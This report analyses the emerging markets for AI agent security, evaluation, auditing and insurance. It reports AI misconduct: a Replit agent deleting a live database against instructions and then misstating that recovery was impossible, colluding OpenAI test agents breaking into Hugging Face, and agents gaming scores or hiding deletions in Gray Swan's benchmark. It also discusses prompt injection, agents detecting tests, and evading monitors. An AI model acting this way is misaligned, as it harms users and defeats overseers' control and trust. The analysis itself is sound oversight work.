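1. An inventory lists the company's agents before anything happens. The start-up Zenity sells software that maps the agents on a network and records each one's settings, tools and data, according to Deutscher (2026), in *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*. Without a list like this, the security team may not know that the sales department has an agent.
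2. Permission controls limit what the agent can reach. It needs the price list but not the folder of contracts. Zenity's software flags excess access, for example when an agent can change a database that it only needs to read.
3. A filter checks the email before the model reads it. If the filter recognises the planted instruction, it can block the email. Another filter can search the agent's reply for confidential data before it leaves.
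4. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools. To send the contracts, the model has to write a request that names a tool (the email program), a recipient and an attachment. The gateway compares this request with the company's rules, such as "send contracts only to the customer who signed them".
5. Monitoring software records each step and compares it with the agent's usual behaviour. Sending 300 contracts to a new address would stand out, and the software could then raise an alarm or shut the agent down.

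Attackers can reword a planted instruction, much as virus writers altered their code to escape signature scanners. A filter strict enough to catch most versions may also block a lot of harmless email. Suppose the company's agents read 100,000 emails a day and ten contain planted instructions. A filter that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest would block nine attacks and about 1,000 harmless emails, so fewer than one in 100 blocked emails would be an attack.

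A gateway checks only the requests that pass through it. Zenity enforces its rules partly through connections to the platforms agents run on. *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) points out that these connections work only as far as each platform allows, and that agents rarely stay on one platform. F5, which is buying Zenity, already handles the network traffic between many companies' applications, so it can block requests there. But F5's product chief, Kunal Anand, conceded that inspecting traffic is no longer enough, because "a perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action".

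Agents are hard to monitor when their normal behaviour keeps changing. An agent can act differently after its developer updates the model or someone connects a new source of data, even if its job stays the same. Kerravala (2026) therefore argues in *Fortinet’s Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation* that companies should recheck an agent after every such change, instead of testing it once before use.

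Most of these controls help less when there is no attacker. If the email is legitimate but the agent attaches another customer's contract by mistake, the first filter has no attack to detect. The gateway will catch the error only if someone has written a rule about which customer may receive which contract. Monitoring might also miss it, because the agent routinely sends one contract to one customer.

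### From Cisco to F5

Large security firms have bought many of the start-ups that developed these products. Most of the 2024 and 2025 prices below come from Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, and several are estimates or come from press reports.

| Announced | Buyer | Company bought | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million |
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million |
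| May 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | About $105 million |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | $250–300 million |
| September 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million |
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million |
| June 2026 | SailPoint | Entro | $200 million |
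| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler | $400 million |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | $95 million |
| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | About $700 million |

Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025, and five more agreements followed between 5 August and 16 September. CrowdStrike and Check Point announced theirs on the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike and Check Point extend their AI security capabilities with new acquisitions* (2025).

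Many of the products in that cluster dealt with chatbots as much as agents. Pangea's software monitored employees' use of outside AI tools, for instance, and Prompt Security's software protected staff from risky AI applications. In 2026 buyers turned to firms that specialised in agents. In February, Check Point bought Cyata, which finds the agents on a company's computers and online services, and Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Koi, which watches agents on employees' machines. Cisco followed with Galileo, Astrix and WideField (Kovar, 2026, *Cisco Bets On WideField Security Acquisition To Tackle Agentic AI Security Gap*), and in August Fortinet announced that it was buying Virtue AI.

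The prices are approximate. Forrester's table lists $300 million for Lakera, but Check Point (2026) reported paying about $190 million in net cash. The difference may include cash Lakera already held, or payments in another form.

The size of the market also depends on what counts as AI security. The 12 deals in the table total roughly $4 billion. Including Proofpoint's October 2026 agreement to buy Varonis for $6.3 billion would more than double that. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Coker, 2026) calls Varonis an AI security specialist, but Varonis became known for controlling who can open company files long before companies used agents.

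Buyers are paying far more than current sales justify. F5 expects Zenity to add $20 million to its revenue this financial year. The price is 35 times that amount, although F5 will own Zenity for only part of the year. F5 also cut its forecast of adjusted earnings per share by about 4 per cent because of the cost of combining the products.

Forrester says the acquirers wanted finished products, expert staff and early customers, but above all did not want to be the only large vendor without an AI security offering. This would explain why so many deals came so close together, since a firm that fears being left out has a reason to buy as soon as its competitors do, whether or not its customers are asking for the product yet.

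Customers of the start-ups may not benefit from the acquisitions. *The AI agent security acquisition wave*, an article by a developer of Pipelock, a competing open-source product, warns that new owners tend to change prices and spend their engineers' time on fitting the product into their own platforms. The article recommends open-source software because customers can keep using the last good version. That is an advantage, but an old version of a filter would soon lose much of its value as attackers change their methods. Forrester sees a benefit for customers who already use the acquirer's platform, since they may get the new protection without connecting another product.

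### AI developers buy security firms too

OpenAI announced in 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes widely used open-source software for testing AI applications. On 13 October Anthropic announced a deal to buy Opaque Systems, and two days later Cohere announced that it was buying AISLE, whose software finds and fixes flaws in other programs.

Opaque works on confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so even the operator of a cloud server cannot read it. Opaque also built a tool called TRACE for verifying what agents do. Opaque's staff are joining Anthropic, and the company is winding down its own business, according to *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (三村, 2026). Confidential computing doesn't stop an agent that has permission to open a company's contracts from emailing them to the wrong person.

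Developers are also building protections into their own products. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system for detecting misuse of its models, including by people who have stolen a customer's password. Customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic said it had designed the system with more than 100 customers and would introduce it in phases starting that autumn.

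A developer can build checks into the model and its software that an outside vendor cannot. But a company that relies on these checks is trusting the developer to find faults in its own product, and a company that uses agents from three developers would have three separate systems to watch.

### What six vendors say they detect

Vendors' public statements give some idea of which dangers they think buyers will pay to avoid. The table sorts six vendors' claims into the three kinds of agent risk and lists data leaks separately because vendors mention them so often. Cisco's claims come from a statement quoted in Gixtools' *Cisco snaps up AI security player Robust Intelligence*, and Lakera's come from SecurityWeek. CrowdStrike's and Fiddler's come mainly from Alspach's *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (2026) and Otto's *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode,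 adding AI observability and testing* (2026).

| Vendor | Outside attacks | Data leaks | Costly mistakes | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco (Robust Intelligence) | Prompt injection, tampered training data, jailbreaks | None named | "Unintentional model outcomes" | None named |
| Check Point (Lakera) | Prompt injection | Data leakage | None named | None named |
| CrowdStrike | Agents that an attacker has taken over | Protects data, in general terms | None named | Agents that stray from their tasks or act abnormally |
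| Palo Alto Networks | Attacks through agents on staff computers | Agents' access to sensitive data | None named | Rogue agents; analysis of "behavioral intent" |
| Zenity | Instructions hidden in ordinary content, such as a calendar invite | Exposed files and passwords | Actions that break the customer's rules | Rogue agents with overly broad permissions |
| Fiddler | None named | None named | Made-up answers | Drifting behaviour |

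Five of the six vendors claim to deal with outside attacks, four with data leaks and three with costly mistakes. Four describe something a misaligned agent might do, but none says its product can find an agent that is hiding its aims. These claims are hard to sort because vendors use "rogue" both for an agent hijacked by an attacker and for one that misbehaves on its own.

CrowdStrike comes closest to addressing misaligned behaviour. Its product chief, AJ Shipley, said that the hardest case is an agent that "behaves abnormally without breaking a business process rule". CrowdStrike's software learns how each agent and the person behind it normally behave, and raises an alarm when the agent departs from that pattern. This should catch a sales agent that starts reading payroll files. It would probably miss an agent that has favoured a certain supplier since its first day, because the software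 would have learned that as normal. An agent that can tell when it is being watched might also behave normally until it has a good opportunity to misbehave.

CrowdStrike also announced an "AI Kill Switch" in November 2026, which lets staff stop a single agent or all of their company's AI. George Kurtz, the chief executive, said the switch works outside the model, where an agent "can't argue with it, rewrite it, or wait it out". This design makes sense for an agent that resists being stopped, but someone still has to notice that the agent needs stopping.

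Fiddler's software traces an agent's decisions and reasoning and keeps records for auditors. Kurtz compared it to an aircraft's flight recorder. The record of actions should be reliable if the agent cannot edit it, but the record of reasoning is less reliable because an agent could write down misleading reasons to hide its real ones.

The six vendors are a small, non-random sample. All are large companies or start-ups that large companies have bought or agreed to buy, and Fiddler will soon belong to CrowdStrike. Cisco's statement dates from 2024, before it bought agent specialists. Vendors also tend to announce the features that sell, so a product may detect more than the table shows. It may also detect less, since none of the statements gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

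### The Replit deletion

Vendors often point to two incidents as reasons to buy their products. In the first, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data.

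No attacker was involved, so a filter for planted instructions would have found nothing. A permission control that stopped the agent from changing the live database would have prevented the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating the databases its agent works on from the live ones, so its customers did not need to buy this protection elsewhere.

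The deletion probably didn't cause the cluster of acquisitions that came just after it. Orrick's *AI Security Pioneer Protect AI To Be Acquired by Palo Alto Networks* (2025) shows that Palo Alto Networks had already agreed to buy Protect AI by 12 May. SentinelOne announced its deal for Prompt Security less than three weeks after the deletion, which is little time to choose a company, inspect it and agree a price. The products that security firms bought that summer mostly filtered text or tracked employees' use of AI tools, which would not have saved Lemkin's database.

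### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second incident was much more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a real company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

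These agents were trying to better understand their test by means that OpenAI did not intend, which is close to the definition of misalignment. They had not followed a planted instruction or simply made a mistake. A product that compared each agent only with its own past behaviour might also have failed to detect how many of them were working together.

On 31 July, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026) reported incidents at Anthropic similar to those at OpenAI.

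California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The suit is about a developer's precautions during its own tests. If California wins, developers will have a stronger reason to contain their agents, but banks and retailers would not be directly required to buy security products.

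The break-in also doesn't make a strong case for agent security products. Companies buy such software from Zenity or CrowdStrike mainly to control their own agents. Hugging Face needed protection from another company's agents, and for that it would have relied on the same kinds of defence it uses against human intruders.

### Did either incident change what companies buy?

The most useful sales figures come from Palo Alto Networks. Its AI security product, Prisma AIRS, had just over 100 customers in the quarter that ended in January 2026 (Eberly, in *Palo Alto Networks Advances Unified Security Platform in Fiscal Q2*). By the end of July it had more than 800 customers and over $100 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). It had grown faster than any of the company's earlier products, but still made up only about 1 per cent of the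 $9.1 billion in recurring revenue from the company's newer products.

The break-in can't have caused most of this growth, because it happened in the last month of that six-month period and large companies usually take months to choose a security product. The Replit deletion came too early to explain the timing well, since Prisma AIRS still had only about 100 customers six months later.

On the same call, the chief executive, Nikesh Arora, listed three turning points from the previous six months: the arrival of OpenClaw, an agent that could work for long periods without supervision; Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws; and the spread of models that companies can run and adapt themselves. He did not include the break-in, but he later called that summer's rogue agents a "wake-up call" when describing the company's product for managing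 identities and permissions. He blamed one agent's escape on access that nobody had properly restricted, the problem this product addresses.

Arora's list suggests a simpler reason for the growth: companies were using many more agents. Palo Alto Networks said traffic from agents on its network security service had grown ninefold in nine months. Customers running that many agents would need to manage the agents' passwords and permissions even if no agent had ever attacked anyone.

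Sellers have responded to the rogue agents. CrowdStrike launched a kill switch and detection of abnormal agents within four months of the break-in, and Kurtz now describes safety as a bigger opportunity than security. It is still unclear how many customers will pay for these features. Orders since August would be better evidence than anything earlier, especially orders from companies that already had agents in July and did not add many more.

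## Evaluators, auditors and insurers of AI

A kill switch can stop an agent, but a buyer learns little from it about the agent's model or the company that trained it. Evaluators test models and study developers' evidence about risk. Auditors check whether a developer's safety claims are true and whether the developer follows a standard. Insurers pay for certain losses, so they need to estimate how likely those losses are.

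### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their agents. It gets most of its money from donations and a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but these companies give it a lot of free access to their models.

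In August 2026 Anthropic published a long argument that its models had posed little risk of catastrophe as of 15 July. METR reviewed the part about misalignment, where Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes these main claims:

- The models are unlikely to be good at doing harm without anyone noticing.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
- The models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed and that affects their behaviour everywhere.
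- Hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations should also do little harm.
- If Anthropic is wrong about some of this, monitoring and other safeguards have a fair chance of preventing a catastrophe.

Anthropic offers four kinds of evidence for the claim about severe hidden misalignment: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, how it trained these models, and tests of the finished models. It says two of these make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

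How much assurance the four checks provide together depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose a misaligned model had a 40 per cent chance of getting past each one. If the checks are independent, its chance of getting past all four is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent. If a single skill, such as recognising tests, gets it past every check, the chance is still 40 per cent. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

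In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

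Limited capability is only temporarily reassuring, since each new model may be more capable. The review was also fairly light, because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR could find gaps in the argument but could not find a hidden aim in a model. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

### More access and more redactions

Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced much wider access for METR's later work. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that the terms give six METR staff access to almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

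Anthropic can still remove confidential details. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping its competitors. METR could state its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

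An unfavourable review can make a developer revise its argument. In May, METR (2026) published its finding that an earlier Anthropic report did not support its conclusion about automated research. METR also published an updated review that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make to the report. But METR cannot fine a developer or delay a model's release.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) is at its best on this lack of power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it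 works in a building that hosts some of them. Its reviews in May and October were critical enough to suggest that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes, though they don't show what it would do if it risked losing access over a harsh verdict.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR employee in a personal capacity, raises a problem that giving auditors more authority would not solve. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to pass. Cotra therefore worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI before the science can support it.

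Developers also decide whether to take part in evaluations. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all joined the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that agents inside these companies would start operating without permission. A developer that refused would have faced criticism at most.

### Gray Swan's cheating test

Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, needs less cooperation because it tests models after their release. On 1 December 2026 it launched a public tracker with results from 17 safety benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. This benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose,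 or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

The scores below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
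|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough to matter to a buyer. A company that gives its agents 10,000 similar tasks a day would see about 80 cases of cheating at the lowest rate and 6,280 at the highest. But each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model with a low score can still cheat often in one of them. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also get the lowest score, 0.8 per cent.

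A high score is a useful warning about misalignment, since these agents met a target while defeating its purpose. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that such models will cause worse trouble when more is at stake. InternetUA mentions supporting research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

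A low score is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers cannot train on them directly, but a model may still recognise a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London evaluator, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13 per cent of test runs to 0.4 per cent. But o3 also noted more often in its reasoning that it was probably in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made it behave better.

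Cheating can also mislead evaluators. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found cheating in all of its tests of what models can do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model may seem to have solved a hard problem when it has only exploited a flaw in the test.

Gray Swan publishes every result, and a developer with a bad one may lose customers. A developer can't easily stop Gray Swan from testing a publicly sold model, whereas security vendors could withdraw from MITRE's tests. But Gray Swan has its own commercial interests. It sells protection for AI systems, and the tracker's prompt-injection results include a version of an Nvidia model under Gray Swan's Cygnet name. Outsiders also can't check whether the scenarios are fair, because the test items are private.

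### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo specialises in testing AI models for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. It started as a non-profit and is now a public benefit corporation. This kind of company can raise money from investors and pay them profits, but its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose.

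Apollo now sells software that monitors coding agents while they work and warns the customer about dangerous or unauthorised actions. This monitoring could produce evidence that laboratory tests cannot, because an agent at work has less reason to suspect it is being tested. But the evidence would come from customers' private projects, so the public may see little of it.

The new structure also changes Apollo's incentives. A firm that sells monitoring might gain sales by reporting alarming behaviour, while a non-profit evaluator would not. If AI developers became large customers, Apollo would also have a reason to avoid offending them. Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has publicly argued for selling safety products despite such risks. The directors' duty to consider the public purpose offers some protection, but usually only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

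### Four levels of audit

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed a more formal system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would get secure access to a developer's confidential information, check its safety and security claims, and compare its practices with a standard. The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

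The proposal has four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. At level 1, auditors examine particular AI systems for a limited time, much as the better outside evaluators do now. At level 2, they see more internal information, look at the company as a whole and rely less on the company's statements. Audits at levels 3 and 4 should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Level 4 involves continuous checks and would be strong enough for governments to rely on in a treaty.

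Brundage and colleagues want all frontier developers to reach level 1 and the most advanced to reach level 2 soon. The top two levels need methods that nobody has fully developed. METR's October review, which relied on one document from Anthropic, would rank near the bottom of this scale, while its work with employee-like access is probably closer to level 2.

An auditor with that access could check, for instance, whether Anthropic's monitoring covers all its internal agents and whether staff investigate the alarms. Target's intruders succeeded partly because nobody acted on alarms like these. But even the highest level mainly protects against a dishonest company. If an honest developer's tests cannot detect a model's hidden aims, an audit can confirm that the developer ran the tests properly and still miss the misalignment.

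Paying auditors is a familiar problem, since certificate authorities and card assessors both depended for income on the companies they checked. The proposal calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. It also calls for experiments with other ways of paying auditors. Brundage's institute, AVERI, promotes audits but does not plan to carry them out. One of its funders is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which arranges AI insurance and would benefit from better evidence about risk.

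### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois will be the first American state to require such audits. Under a law signed in July 2026, large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law will create demand for auditors, including from developers that would never have volunteered for an audit.

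California and New York rely on disclosure instead. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit severe risks. California's law, in force since January 2026, also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires such reports within 72 hours.

California's definition of an incident includes one form of misalignment. A developer must report a model that deceives it to evade controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. As with breach notices, the developer can only report what it detects, but an auditor could at least check whether it was looking for such deception.

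The penalties are small for large developers. California and New York define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue. Developers also write their own frameworks, and an audit against a vague framework would be easy to pass. The value of the Illinois rule will therefore depend on what auditors measure developers against, as well as on who chooses and pays the auditors.

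### Britain's assurance market

Britain has a wider assurance market, most of which has little to do with frontier developers. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 firms that supplied AI assurance in Britain. They earned an estimated £1.01 billion from it and employed 12,572 people. The department thought that if the government removed some obstacles, the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 18 per cent a year.

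Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in AI assurance. The rest included consultancies and technology companies that offered it alongside other services. The work ranges from checking recruitment software for bias to advising on data protection, so the total is very weak evidence of how much anyone spends looking for misalignment.

The department's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025) describes four obstacles:

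- Quality: buyers cannot easily tell good assurance from bad, and the field lacks agreed standards.
- Skills: the work needs an unusual mix of technical, legal and ethical knowledge.
- Access to information: developers hesitate to show assessors their models and data.
- Innovation: firms have few places to develop new methods together.

The quality problem is close to Akerlof's market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. The department considered certifying individual assessors, certifying their methods or accrediting whole firms, and thought certifying individuals was the most promising. It judged the field too immature to start this immediately, so it planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need. It also promised £11 million for research into new methods.

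Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied how buyers can get information about AI products. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) proposed that suppliers complete a standard "system card" with evidence about a product's performance, security, legality and ethics. A government buyer could require the card in its contract. Large buyers can insist on such terms, but a small firm that rents a popular model has to accept whatever its developer publishes.

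### What ordinary policies exclude

Many companies already have some insurance against AI failures without having asked for it. A general liability policy covers injuries, property damage and some other harms, such as libel, that a business causes. If it doesn't mention AI, it may well cover an injury that a chatbot causes. Property policies were similarly unclear about cyberattacks before NotPetya.

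Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, written by Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording for much of the industry. Suppose a restaurant's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a dish contains no nuts, and the customer becomes seriously ill. Verisk's broader exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, so the restaurant would pay the claim itself. A narrower version removes cover only for harms such as libel, so this claim would still be insured.

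Some insurers have gone further. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms, which excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had sought regulators' permission to offer AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them. Insurers can choose whether to add these exclusions, so two companies with otherwise similar policies may now have very different protection.

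Insurers are particularly worried about receiving many claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that led to thousands of claims. Many companies build their agents on the same few models, so a fault in one model could affect them all, much as CrowdStrike's faulty update affected many companies at once.

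### Policies tied to a technical standard

Other insurers sell the cover that these exclusions remove. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay legal costs and damages when an AI product performs worse than expected. Armilla tests the product first. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from an initial 95 per cent to 85 per cent, for example, the policy could cover the resulting losses.

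The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, ties insurance to its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. Its founders include former employees of Anthropic and METR. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. A company that sells an agent goes through roughly these steps:

1. An approved auditor checks the company's policies and technical controls against the standard.
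2. Testers try to make the agent leak data, invent answers or take actions it should not.
3. The company fixes serious failures and receives a certificate, which it has to renew each year.
4. Testers repeat the technical tests at least every quarter.
5. Insurers use the results to decide whether to offer cover and at what price.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced an insurance policy based on this process in February 2026, after more than 5,000 simulated tests. The agent's seller pays for certification and insurance, and customers see the certificate but usually not the detailed results. The insurer may charge more or refuse cover after a bad result, so it has more reason than a card assessor to want honest tests, provided that whoever sets the tests also loses money when claims come in.

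AIUC has said its policies can cover up to $50 million in losses from failures such as invented answers, data leaks and copyright infringement. A single mistake often costs little. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot gave wrong information about a refund. But if an AI agent wrongly promised $150 refunds to 4,000 customers, the company would owe $600,000, and a policy with a $100,000 deductible would pay $500,000.

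The insurer might not need to know why the agent made those promises, because a policy could cover the resulting loss whether the cause was a mistake or a hidden aim, unless its wording excluded one of them. The policy's limit matters more in a disaster. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A $50 million policy would pay at most a twentieth of that sum, and victims would have to recover the rest from the companies responsible, if those companies could still pay.

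## What the cases share: timing, triggers and consolidation

The markets for securing, evaluating and insuring AI are too new to tell how they will turn out. The older markets have records long enough to test three common claims: that protection arrives faster with each computing shift, that it arrives only after an incident, and that large firms eventually take over the market.

The table lists five dates for each case and who decided what counted as a good product. Some dates are rough. The date for the first cloud scanner, for example, is the year its maker started.

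| Case | Wide use | First product | Incident people credit | Name in use | Consolidation | Who set the test of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframe access control | About 1969 | 1976 | None | No clear date | 1981–87 | US Department of Defense |
| Antivirus software | Mid-1980s | 1987 | Michelangelo, 1992 | No clear date | 1990–98 | Virus Bulletin, with a list from vendors' staff |
| Firewalls | Early 1990s | 1991 | Morris worm, 1988 | By 1994 | From 1995, never complete | Customers' own auditors |
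| Website certificates | Mid-1990s | Mid-1990s | None for sales; DigiNotar, 2011, for public logs | No clear date | 2010–17 | Browser makers |
| Card security assessments | 1990s | 2004 | None | 2004 | No clear date | Card networks |
| Cyber insurance | 1990s | Late 1990s | Ransomware, about 2020 | No clear date | None so far | Insurers |
| Endpoint detection (EDR) | Mid-1980s | By 2011 | Google, 2010; Sony, 2014 | 2013 | From 2013 | MITRE |
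| Cloud security | Mid-2010s | 2010 | Capital One, 2019 | By 2019 | 2018–26 | Existing compliance rules |
| AI agent security | 2025–26 | By 2024, mostly for chatbots | Replit, 2025; Hugging Face, 2026 | Not settled | From 2024 | Not settled |

EDR is a poor example of a security industry created by a computing shift. Offices had used personal computers for about 25 years when EDR appeared, but intruders had changed how they worked.

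Buyers also tended to wait years for a shared test. The Orange Book came out seven years after the first mainframe security product, the WildList six years after the first antivirus products, and MITRE's tests at least seven years after the first EDR tools. Some buyers had earlier ratings, but vendors had paid for them, as McAfee did in 1992.

### The wait for protection

Amazon began renting out servers in 2006. The delay before security companies emerged to protect them was four years if measured to Dome9 in 2010, and 14 years if measured to Wiz in 2020. For the other shifts, the delay depends just as much on the endpoint chosen.

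| Shift | Clock starts | Early stop | Wait | Late stop | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframe time-sharing | 1969 | IBM's RACF, 1976 | 7 years | RACF with protection by default, 1983 | 14 years |
| Personal computers | About 1985 | Antivirus software, 1987 | 2 years | Naming of EDR, 2013 | 28 years |
| Cloud | 2006 | Dome9, 2010 | 4 years | Wiz, 2020 | 14 years |
| AI agents | 2023 | AI security start-ups, by 2024 | About 1 year | Not yet known | Still running |

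The short waits fell from seven years to two, rose to four, and then fell to about one. The long waits doubled and then halved. Neither shows a steady trend, and four shifts are too few to establish one.

Claims that the wait is shrinking usually mix early and late end points. Rebholz acknowledges that firewalls and antivirus software became popular as personal computer use grew, but counts that wait as lasting until 2013. No one can yet apply the same late end point to agents.

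Moving the start date also changes the answer. Rebholz says the cloud became mainstream only in the mid-2010s, which would make Dome9 several years early. According to Schrager's *Reflections on 54 Years of Mainframe Security*, IBM had a mainframe access control package for its own use in 1970. Its staff had some protection about a year after time-sharing reached ordinary customers, who waited another six years to buy any.

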